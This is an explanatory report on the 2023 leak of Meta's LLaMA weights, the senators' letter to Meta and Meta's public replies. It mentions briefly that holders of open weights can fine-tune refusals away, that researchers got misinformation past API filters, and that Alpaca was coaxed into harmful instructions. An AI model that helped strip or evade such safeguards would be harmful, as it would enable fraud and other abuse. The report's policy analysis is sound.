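# The US Senate letter to Meta over the 2023 LLaMA leak, and Meta's reply

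## LLaMA's release to researchers and the leak of March 2023

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the models only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody put the files on a public file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. On 6 June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking him to account for the release. Six weeks later Meta released a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed commercial use.

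### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts the next word of its training text well. Nearly all of the cost of making a model goes into this training. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run or alter the model without its maker's help or knowledge.

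Most large developers in early 2023 did not release their models' weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered their newest models only through consumer products or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to the company's servers), according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023). A company that works this way can log what users ask, filter the answers, close an account or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's computer. Filters on a company's server can also fail, though the company can tighten them afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), pointed to research by Daniel Kang and others that got misinformation past the filters of models behind an API.

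Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to people it had approved, and it relied on them not to pass the files on. The weights were therefore not what developers call "open weights", which anyone may download.

### What Meta had built

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described models of four sizes, trained on text that was already public. Filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive made up 67% of it, and C4, another cleaned collection of web text, made up 15%. The rest was Wikipedia articles in 20 languages, computer code from GitHub, two collections of books, scientific papers, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The training text totaled about 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

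| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Processor-hours for training | Score on MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 82,432 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 135,168 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 530,432 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 1,022,362 | 63.4 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, scored 43.9% on it, and LLaMA-13B scored higher with less than a tenth of the parameters. LLaMA-13B also beat GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks in the paper, though often narrowly. It scored 79.2 against GPT-3's 78.9 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and was slightly behind on two other common-sense tests. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model was competitive with the best models Google and DeepMind had described, though it trailed them by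 a few points on MMLU. By September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader, and both were far beyond any model in the LLaMA paper of early 2023.

The small size was deliberate. Earlier researchers had recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens of text to get the best performance from a fixed training budget. Touvron and colleagues cared more about the cost of running the model afterwards, which recurs with every use, and longer training could make a smaller model perform as well as a larger one. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, five times as many, and found that it was still improving.

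For people outside large companies, the main consequence was that LLaMA needed less memory. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, downloaded the complete set of files and counted 235 billion bytes, which works out at two bytes per parameter. At that rate, LLaMA-13B takes up 26 gigabytes, and Touvron and colleagues could run it on a single data-centre graphics processor, which a student or hobbyist could rent for a couple of dollars an hour. GPT-3 would take up 350 gigabytes and need five of the largest such processors then in common use.

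LLaMA was a base model, which Meta had trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests. Presser, who posts on GitHub as shawwn (2023), compared it to the autocomplete in an email program. A user who wanted an explanation of relativity had to type the opening words of one and let the model continue. Turning a base model into something like ChatGPT takes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen to change how the model behaves. Touvron and colleagues tried one brief round of fine-tuning, and the 65-billion-parameter model's score on the MMLU benchmark rose from 63.4% to 68.9%.

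Meta's researchers also tested LLaMA for some harms. On a set of about 100,000 prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, the largest model produced the most toxic responses, and its toxicity rose further when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful answer. Other tests measured social stereotypes and truthfulness. None measured how much the model would help someone write malware or commit fraud, and the researchers acknowledged that the tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

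### The terms of access

Meta said it shared LLaMA because too few people could study such models. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that the cost of training and running large models kept researchers from understanding how they work, which held back efforts to reduce bias, toxicity and false statements. Zuckerberg wrote the same day that Meta was "committed to this open model of research", according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases LLaMA to democratize access to large language AI models* (2023).

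The licence allowed research but not commercial use, a restriction Meta said was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Academic researchers and people at government bodies, civil-society organisations and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world could apply, and Meta would decide case by case. The instructions in Meta's public code repository, *LLaMA*, told applicants to fill in a Google form. Those approved received an email with a signed web link, which they pasted into a short download script. The code for running the models was freely available to everyone, so a member of the public needed only the link to get a working copy.

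Industry researchers and well-known enthusiasts complained that Meta had turned down their requests for access to LLaMA for no apparent reason, according to 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked*.

### The leak, day by day

On 3 March 2023, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the model, as The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reported. A torrent is a small file that lets people download a larger one from each other over the BitTorrent network, so there is no central copy to delete. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March, but most accounts give 3 March.

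The same day, a GitHub user filed a pull request (a proposed edit to a project's files) asking Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's page, ostensibly to save Meta bandwidth. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* interpreted the request as mockery of the application process, which seems right.

Presser then made the files much easier to get. While the torrent was slowly downloading, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a download script. Whoever made the torrent had left their personal link to Meta's servers in it, and the link still worked. Presser published the link, and Meta shut it off within about two hours. Ninety minutes after that, by his account, he had copied everything to a commercial storage service and pointed his script there instead. He assumed that thousands of people used it. The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante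 compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

Meta's first known takedown demand came on 6 March. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, made it public and warned users against uploading the weights. Vice reported that the repository Meta wanted removed was on GitHub, but according to other accounts it was on Hugging Face, which would better explain why Delangue announced the demand.

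Two weeks later, on 20 March, a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's repository. The notice alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, and GitHub applied it to all 403 repositories in the network. Presser had put a script on GitHub that fetched the weights from elsewhere, so the notice could do nothing about the torrent. Presser had already written in the repository's notes that the torrent "isn't going anywhere". Meta's use of copyright later drew some criticism. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* relayed a Business Insider report that the company had used copyright law to protect its model while arguing against that law for everyone else.

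Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak publicly. Its spokesperson told Vice that Meta had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models. The spokesperson said that although "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", the company still believed its release strategy would "balance responsibility and openness". Meta did not suggest that it would tighten its vetting.

The leaker's identity is only partly known. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the files' origin, and reporters that month named nobody beyond the 4chan handle "llamanon". The best evidence is the link inside the torrent, since Meta sent such links to approved applicants. Presser inferred that the leaker was one of those applicants and probably not a Meta employee, and he expected Meta to be able to match the link to a name. Harris (2023), who had worked on Meta's responsible-AI team but had left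 the company by then, also wrote in *What happens when open source AI falls into the wrong hands?* that a researcher with approved access was responsible. The link would show whose access the leaker used, but it would not quite prove who posted the torrent, because an approved applicant could have shared the link or lost control of it.

### What people built

Hobbyists began by reducing the memory the models needed. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that on 4 March one user had the 7-billion-parameter model running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, an amount that an expensive gaming card can provide. By 9 March there were instructions for cards with 6 gigabytes, which cedrickchee (2023) collected in *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer*. The method stored each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model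 to between 3 and 4 gigabytes but made it somewhat less accurate. On 10 March the developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on computers without a powerful graphics processor.

The best-known early product was Alpaca, which a Stanford University team made by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples of instructions with good responses. The team generated the examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model, in the style of a method called self-instruct, in which a model expands a small set of human-written tasks into a large one. Unlike LLaMA-7B, which only continued text, Alpaca followed instructions. Stanford took its public version offline on 21 March, citing hosting costs and safety concerns, but left the code and the recipe available.

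Fine-tuning of this sort was very cheap. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that another group built on LLaMA, cost about $300 to train, according to *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. Meta's own training run for LLaMA-13B would have cost around $270,000 at the $2 an hour that Presser quoted for renting a suitable processor, and anyone who had the weights was spared that expense. On 6 March Presser guessed that a research group would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT "within a year or so", but Alpaca, a rough version of that, took about two weeks at most.

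Stanford's Alpaca model is limited evidence of the leak's effects, because Stanford was the kind of applicant Meta had in mind and its researchers could have done the same work with approved access. The leak allowed anybody else to repeat that work, including people who wanted a model trained to comply with requests that a commercial chatbot would refuse.

### Harmful or useful?

The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish called the release a terrible idea and expected "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that nobody knew the full range of what these models could do, so each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to find a dangerous ability in it (CyberScoop, *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, 2023).

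In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a wave of disinformation would follow. They argued that false text was already very cheap to produce, so making it cheaper would change little. Models only slightly less capable, such as GPT-J, had been free to download for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented case of malicious use. They did see a danger in personalised conversation, which can persuade people more effectively than a single message sent to everyone. Presser similarly argued that people had called GPT-2 dangerous in 2019, but it had caused no wide-scale harm in the four years since. Yet when The Verge asked him whether the leak was dangerous, he also described how someone might connect a model to a telephone and have it spend all day persuading elderly people to reveal their bank details.

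The record of earlier models was fair evidence against an immediate flood of spam, but weaker evidence against Clark's concern, which was about abilities that no one had yet found. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, offered another reassurance that week, telling The Verge that computing power would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA. That was true of the largest model, but the instructions for 6-gigabyte cards appeared a day after the article.

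People who welcomed the leak mostly talked about power. Di Ferrante thought freely available models were a net good because they kept OpenAI and a few other companies from becoming the only ones able to offer such systems. Presser looked forward to an assistant that would run on his own machine and read his email without sending it to anyone.

Biderman was more troubled by the breach of trust, which she thought would make companies less willing to share models with academics. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Meta had tried to strike a sensible balance but landed "in the worst place of all". He said ordinary people still had no easy way to use or examine LLaMA, while any malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

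## The senators' case against the release

### From the hearing to the letter

On 16 May 2023 Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing on AI by playing a recording that sounded like him. Voice-cloning software had imitated his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing, the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its ranking member (the senior senator from the minority party). Blumenthal argued that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He wanted AI companies to "test their systems, disclose known risks, and allow independent researcher access", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

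At a hearing where Meta had no witness, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that his company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, partly with outside experts who tried to make it misbehave. He suggested that the government might license and test models above some threshold of capability.

Blumenthal and Hawley sent their letter to Zuckerberg three weeks later. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Hawley's office (2023) presented the letter as a follow-up to the hearing. The senators held Meta to much the same standard of testing and disclosure that Altman had described.

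### The argument

The U.S. Senate (2023) letter begins by acknowledging the benefits of openness. The senators accepted that outsiders with full access to a model could find weaknesses and help fix them, and could do research that was harder with closed systems such as GPT-4. They also worried that if only a few companies had the expertise, those companies would stifle competition.

The senators' main objection was that nobody can recall weights after releasing them. LLaMA, they wrote, would "always be available to bad actors". They acknowledged that closed models are abused too, citing reports that people had used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud, but argued that the maker of a closed model can still change it in response. They limited this argument to "this stage of technology's development".

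The senators also argued that Meta should have seen the leak coming. Narayanan and Kapoor had reached a similar view in March, writing in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that thousands of people had access to the model and that at least one of them would very probably want to leak it. For example, if 2,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a file, and they act independently, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Vetting can lower each person's chance, but it would have to be extremely good to make a leak unlikely in a group that size.

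The senators concluded from this that Meta needed a plan in case the weights became public, and they found no sign of one. They wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" and contrasted its documents with the longer ones OpenAI had published for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### The nine questions

The senators asked Zuckerberg to answer by 15 June, which gave him nine days. In shortened form, they asked:

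1. What risk assessments did Meta make, before the release, of LLaMA reaching people it had not approved? How many researchers did it approve, how did it vet them, what safeguards did it use, and whom did it consult?
2. What has Meta done since then to limit the damage and track misuse, including fraud and spam on its own platforms?
3. What did it do during and after training to keep the model from helping with fraud, self-harm and cybercrime?
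4. Has it changed its policies on sharing models, and what has it learned?
5. Did it consider other forms of access, such as an API or a restricted environment run by Meta?
6. Does it have rules for when a model should not be public, based for example on size or ability?
7. How does it weigh risks before releasing a sophisticated model, and can it publish that work, as OpenAI did in its "system card" for GPT-4?
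8. Did it train LLaMA on data from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp?
9. When does it use its users' personal data for AI research?

The first, fifth and sixth questions were the most useful, because only Meta could answer them. The public record already covered some of the others. Meta's copyright notice to GitHub, which bears on question 2, was public. On question 8, Touvron and colleagues had listed seven sources of training text, none of them a Meta service. That question became more relevant with later models. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta disclosed that Llama 4's training data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its assistant.

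### How the senators described Meta's motives

The senators put "leak" in quotation marks in their first sentence. They later wrote that Meta "has described the release as a leak", but they cited no statement by the company, and its spokesperson had neither confirmed nor denied a leak in March. They were also suspicious of the research aim. They wrote that Meta, by "purporting" to release LLaMA for research on abuse, had in effect given abusers a powerful tool, but they acknowledged that the stated aim of promoting safety research "may have merit".

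Senator Hawley's office went further in its announcement, saying that Meta had "only purported" to limit the release to approved researchers. That seems unfair. Meta's application process failed, but it was real, and researchers complained at the time that it had turned them down.

In their most pointed remark about Meta's motives, the senators wrote that although Meta called the release a leak, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, "has stated that open models are key to its commercial ...". They gave no source. The most likely source is an interview in a May 2023 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, in which LeCun said, "The platform that will win will be the open one."

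LeCun was predicting which kind of platform would prevail, and he did not mention Meta's revenue. The Times reporter wrote that if every developer built on Meta's tools, it "could help entrench the company". The senators' paraphrase is therefore closer to the article's analysis than to LeCun's words. It is still a reasonable inference, since Meta was building an open platform and LeCun, its chief scientist, presumably expected the company to benefit if the open platform won.

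This does not show that Meta wanted the leak, since LLaMA's licence forbade commercial use and Meta sent takedown notices after the files spread. In the same interview, LeCun also gave a reason that the senators partly shared, asking whether people wanted every AI system "under the control of a couple of powerful American companies".

### Checking the factual claims

To show that LLaMA lacked safeguards, the senators compared how it and ChatGPT respond to a request for a note "pretending to be someone's son" who is in trouble and needs money. They wrote that ChatGPT refuses, while LLaMA produces the note. They did not report who ran the test, which size of LLaMA they used or what the settings were, so nobody can repeat it exactly.

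The result is plausible because LLaMA was a base model. Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* warned that the model had not been trained with human feedback and could therefore generate toxic, offensive or incorrect text. In such training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Much of ChatGPT's tendency to refuse requests comes from this kind of training. A base model only continues text, so it might continue the senators' instruction by writing the note or by adding another instruction, as if the first were an item in a list. Touvron and colleagues found that the largest LLaMA could follow basic instructions without fine-tuning, which makes the note the more likely outcome.

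The comparison was therefore between a finished product, ChatGPT, and an unfinished one, LLaMA. OpenAI's own base models would presumably have written the note too, but OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-4. The example helps the senators here, since everyone who downloaded LLaMA got a model with no refusals to overcome. It is weaker evidence of danger, because anybody can write such a note by hand, and ChatGPT probably refused mainly because the request included the word "pretending". It would very likely have written a letter from a son to his parents about money trouble.

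Training LLaMA to refuse harmful requests would also have been only a partial remedy, because people who have the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. Reuters reporters Pomfret and Pang (2024) noted in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI named "the removal of safeguards within the model" as a security risk.

The senators' harshest criticism was that in the paper and model card Meta "appears not to have even considered the ethical implication of its public release". They also complained that Meta had described little testing "aside from technical measurements of bias". But the model card has a section headed "Ethical considerations", where Meta wrote that the training data contained offensive and biased material which the model would probably reproduce. Meta also wrote that nobody should use the model for decisions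 "central to human life", and included misinformation among the risks. The only mitigation it listed was filtering web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia text and the pages Wikipedia cites, which would do little to prevent fraud.

The paper reports tests of truthfulness and toxicity as well as bias. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, the largest LLaMA answered truthfully 57% of the time, against 28% for GPT-3. On a test of social stereotypes, where a lower score means less bias, it scored 66.6, slightly better than GPT-3's 67.2.

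The senators' claim is wrong if taken broadly, because Meta did consider ethical questions and published some results. It is right in a narrower sense. The paper's main text and the model card do not discuss what would happen if the weights reached people Meta had not approved, and they report no test of whether the model would help with scams or malware. Meta may have considered these things privately, and the senators asked in their first question whether it had.

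Two smaller claims also need correcting. The senators wrote that pornographic deepfakes of real people made with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". In the Fast Company headline they cited, 96% is the share of online deepfake videos that were pornographic. It is not the share showing women, and it does not describe Stable Diffusion's images. The senators also wrote that Stanford took down Alpaca, its chatbot built on LLaMA, over incorrect and troubling answers. That was mostly right, but the headline they cited also mentioned rising costs.

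### Objections from researchers and industry

Several experts attacked the letter that week in interviews with VentureBeat. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, was the most measured. He favoured rules and norms for everyone who develops or uses large models, and he accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation. But he argued that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that anyone could already download. He did not consider the release "an unacceptable risk", and thought it was often better to regulate the uses of a technology than its availability.

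Parameter counts understate the difference, however. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, GPT-NeoX scored 33.6% in the comparison by Touvron and colleagues, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. LLaMA-13B, with fewer parameters, scored about 13 points higher, and the largest LLaMA about 30 points higher. The leak therefore gave the public much more capable models to run, as the senators had written. These scores do not show whether the leak was dangerous, since MMLU does not measure how much a model helps a criminal. Regulating uses, as Manning preferred, also works better for identifiable companies than for anonymous people running a model at home.

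Vipul Ved Prakash, chief executive of Together, thought the senators had misunderstood spam. He had helped build a widely used anti-spam system and said spammers would not bother with language models, because "there are significantly cheaper ways of creating spam messages". Prakash had a stake in the question, since Together was reproducing LLaMA's training data to build its own open models. But he is probably right about bulk email, where sending another million copies of one message costs almost nothing.

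For fraud, however, Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Phishing* argues that scams are limited by the labour of persuading the people who reply to send money, and that language models can take over that labour. Researchers disagree about whether scammers want better prose. Narayanan and Kapoor first cited a paper by Cormac Herley, who argued that Nigerian scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people answer. They later added an objection from Jenna Burrell, who had done years of fieldwork and found that the scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. If she is right, fluent text is useful to scammers.

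William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, doubted that Washington could do anything useful. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had just released a 40-billion-parameter model that he and Manning considered better than LLaMA. "Tell the UAE they can't make the model public?" he asked. One reply is that this model arrived about three months after the leak, so Meta's release still made such a model available sooner. Another is that any developer could excuse its own release by arguing that someone else will soon release a similar model.

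Events since then have mostly strengthened Falcon's point. In 2024 a Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. That argument suited Meta, but by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. American restrictions alone would not have kept capable weights off the internet, though they might have changed whose weights people used and when.

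Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objected that the letter was a form of pressure. He called it a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else", and expected lawmakers to pressure the companies that host open models next. He argued that Congress could regulate open source this way without passing a law. The senators did remind Zuckerberg that Congress was considering legislation and that Meta was under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. But they did not ask Meta to withdraw anything or to stop releasing models. Legislators also need to learn what companies do in order to write sensible rules, and a published letter is a fairly mild way to request that information.

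Falcon also said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". He offered no evidence beyond the timing. The senators praised OpenAI's documentation, but they also listed misuses of ChatGPT and warned against letting a few firms dominate the field.

### What people did with the models

Most of the harms in the letter were predictions. The senators wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting LLaMA. As evidence of actual use, they cited people automating Tinder profiles and conversations, and the withdrawn Alpaca demonstration, neither of which was a case of a LLaMA user defrauding or hacking anyone.

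VICE's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot* describes another early case, in which one person built a LLaMA chatbot for the messaging service Discord and it produced racial slurs. At Stanford, researcher Moussa Doumbouya got Alpaca to give instructions for disposing of a dead body and to write comments supporting Hitler's views. He told colleagues that distributing it would be like leaving "a grenade" in a grocery store, according to the New York Times article. These outputs show what the models would produce on request, but they are not evidence that anyone outside the laboratory came to harm.

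In March 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. The letter came three months after the leak, and its examples did not include such a case. This is only moderate evidence against the predictions of an immediate wave of abuse, because a developer has no record of how people use a model on a private computer. When a colleague asked whether malicious users might simply be harder to catch, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that software for detecting machine-written text works fairly well on large collections, though not on single messages. Such software might detect a flood of machine-written spam, but it might not show that LLaMA had written it.

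The most serious documented case concerned military research, which the senators had not mentioned. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) described ChatBIT, a model for answering military questions. Two of the six researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The team fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on about 100,000 dialogue records it had gathered online.

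Accounts differ on which model that was. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it was "Llama 2 13B", released in February 2023, but Llama 2 was not released until July. Pakistan Today's version of the same Reuters story has "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also called the model Llama 2, but the training corpus he described, of one trillion tokens, and the February 2023 paper he cited are those of the first LLaMA. The Chinese researchers themselves called it LLaMA-13B. It was almost certainly the first LLaMA, the model in the senators' letter. It is not known whether the team used a leaked copy.

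Zhang and colleagues found that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on LLaMA, by only 1.6 to 3.2 points on four scores based on how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and the researchers did not say whether it had entered service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is somewhat misleading, because fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training. Stanford made Alpaca with about half as many examples.

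Researchers at two Chinese arms companies also published work on military uses of Llama 2. According to Cheung, researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China used the model to help train a system for jamming enemy radar, and in one simulation this raised the scores for jamming strategies by roughly 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at a science institute under Norinco explored using Llama 2 for simulated troops in exercises. Better vetting of LLaMA's applicants would not have affected either project, because both used a model that Meta had chosen to release openly.

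## Meta's reply and its account of its motives

### No published answer

No written answer from Meta to the nine questions appears to be public, though Meta may still have sent one. Companies often answer members of Congress privately and leave the recipient to decide whether to publish. Senator Ed Markey published Meta's October 2023 answer to a different letter, but Blumenthal and Hawley may have chosen not to do the same. An answer could also be in the subcommittee's files or among the exhibits in a lawsuit.

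Meta may not have replied by mid-July, though the evidence is slight. Oremus and Nix described the letter in *Meta has its own ideas about AI regulation*, a Washington Post newsletter published on 11 July, almost four weeks after the senators' deadline. They had just interviewed Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, but mentioned no reply.

Meta's public reply consists of statements Zuckerberg and Clegg made in the six weeks or so after the letter, and not all of these statements responded to the senators.

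### What Zuckerberg and Clegg said

Zuckerberg declined VentureBeat's request for comment on the letter. At a company-wide meeting that week, he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research". According to a New York Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, he also told staff that "democratizing" AI suited Meta's product plans, which called for many different AI systems rather than a single dominant one.

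Zuckerberg gave his fullest account in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 8 June. Neither man mentioned the senators while discussing LLaMA's release, and they may have recorded the conversation before the letter arrived. Zuckerberg said that Meta had limited the first version to research because it was unsure whether to allow commercial use. When Fridman suggested that Meta had probably anticipated the leak, Zuckerberg answered only that it had shared the model with researchers. He later acknowledged that, with so many researchers holding copies, "it did leave the building", a fairly plain admission of a leak that Meta had not confirmed in March.

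Zuckerberg did not seem troubled by the leak. He said people had generally respected the licence, and that no reputable company was trying to put LLaMA into a commercial product. But the senators were worried about fraudsters, who have no reputation to protect and no reason to follow the licence.

Fridman also asked what Meta had learned that would help it release the next version safely. Zuckerberg talked about fine-tuning, saying that outside groups had tried many ways of making LLaMA safer and that Meta could borrow the best of them. He did not discuss vetting or how the files had leaked. He said the next version would have the latest safety precautions and, about releasing it openly, that "the question is how to do it".

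Clegg was more combative when he spoke to Oremus and Nix on 11 July, the day the Financial Times published his article on AI policy. He said Meta "obviously" had not intended the whole model to become public, but he thought the results had been good because people experimenting with LLaMA had found things that large companies would not necessarily have found alone. He also thought that keeping models "under lock and key" was misguided and that the industry did not need the kind of licensing regime Sam Altman had suggested to the subcommittee in May.

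Clegg said he had also discussed AI policy with White House officials, European commissioners and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. The White House had invited four AI chief executives to a meeting that May, but not Zuckerberg.

### The argument for openness

Meta's main safety argument was that outside researchers can spot problems that a company's own teams would take much longer to find. In the Financial Times article, which Social Media Today quoted at length, Clegg said it was therefore a mistake to assume that releasing weights makes a system more vulnerable. His example was BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot. Researchers found that they could trick it into remembering misinformation, and Meta made its successor, BlenderBot 3, more resistant. Zuckerberg similarly told Fridman that open-source software tends to be more secure because more people examine it for holes.

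The senators had accepted much of this, but their objection concerned what happens after someone finds a fault. When volunteers fix a hole in an open-source web server, the people running it install the new version because they want their server to be secure. A person using a language model for fraud has no such reason to update, and releasing BlenderBot 3 did not change the copies of BlenderBot 2 already in circulation. Clegg's example is good evidence that openness can make the next model safer, but it does not help much with misuse of the current one.

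Zuckerberg and Clegg also argued that the models of 2023 were far from dangerous. Zuckerberg called them "very basic tools" and said LLaMA was about a tenth of the size of the largest models from OpenAI and Google, though he was guessing about OpenAI's. Clegg wrote that the worst warnings concerned hypothetical systems several technological leaps away, and that people were "in the foothills debating the perils we might find at the mountaintop". A week later, he said the models Meta was releasing were "far, far, far short" of the feared kind and in many ways "quite stupid", according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023). The computer scientist Wendy Hall had compared releasing such a model to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb, a comparison Clegg called "complete hyperbole".

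This was a reasonable answer to fears of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but the senators had asked instead about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Even a fairly weak model can help with some of these. Size was also a poor measure of LLaMA's abilities, as its MMLU scores had shown.

Meta would have done better to argue that LLaMA added little to what criminals could already do, as Narayanan and Kapoor had. Clegg came close to this argument on 19 July, when he said that companies had no choice about whether open models should exist, because developers were releasing them "all the time already".

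Meta's other argument was about the concentration of power. Zuckerberg told Fridman that training a state-of-the-art model took hundreds of millions of dollars of infrastructure, which few organisations could afford. If one of them publishes its weights, everybody else can start from the finished model. In a passage quoted in National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*, Clegg wrote that it was not sustainable for a few large corporations to keep such a basic technology to themselves.

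Zuckerberg illustrated the argument in a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article by imagining a superintelligent lawyer. He argued that if only one person could hire it, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today (summarised in 新智元's *小扎炮轰AI末日论* (2026), a Chinese news article). The example suits his argument because each side in a lawsuit has a lawyer, so equal ability cancels out. Fraud suits it less well, because the scammer picks the moment and the victim's own assistant helps only if the victim thinks to consult it.

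Both men limited the argument. Zuckerberg said that if Meta had something closer to superintelligence, it would need to think much harder about release, and that it had not decided what it would do. Clegg acknowledged that more advanced systems "may necessitate a different response", and implied to Oremus and Nix that very capable models might need licensing. This was a concession, since a licence would give government the final say. But neither man said how capable a model would have to be or who would measure it, although the senators' sixth question had asked whether Meta had such a rule.

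### How much of the letter Meta answered

On the questions about LLaMA itself, Meta's public statements and documents leave the following record:

| Subject | What Meta made public | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing the risk of a leak | That it had not intended full publication | Unanswered |
| Number and vetting of researchers | The groups eligible to apply, with case-by-case review; no number or detailed criteria | Partly answered |
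| Tracking copies and misuse | Takedown notices, and Zuckerberg's remark that companies respected the licence; nothing on fraud or spam | Partly answered |
| Lessons for later releases | Better fine-tuning; nothing on vetting | Partly answered |
| An API or restricted environment instead | A general case against keeping models "under lock and key" | Unanswered |
| Training LLaMA on users' data | A list of training sources that included no Meta service | Answered |

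The most important omission from Meta's reply is any discussion of risk assessment. Saying whether it had predicted the leak would have been awkward for Meta either way. If it had, its application process could not have been much of a safeguard, and if it had not, it had missed something Narayanan and Kapoor considered close to inevitable.

Zuckerberg told Fridman that outside programmers had rewritten the software for running LLaMA so well that Meta needed much less computing power to run its own versions. He did not present this as a reason for giving researchers the weights instead of API access, but it is a fair one, because the programmers could not have done that work through an API. It does not explain why every approved applicant needed the weights. Someone studying bias in the model's answers, for example, could probably have used an API.

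The senators had also asked for a document like OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. In his Financial Times article, Clegg pointed to 22 "system cards" Meta had recently released, but those explained how Facebook and Instagram rank and recommend content.

Zuckerberg slightly confused Meta's one clear answer when he told Fridman that Meta was training the next model on more data "from across our services", which sounds like users' posts. But in July, Meta said that Llama 2's training data included nothing from its products or services.

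### What Meta stood to gain

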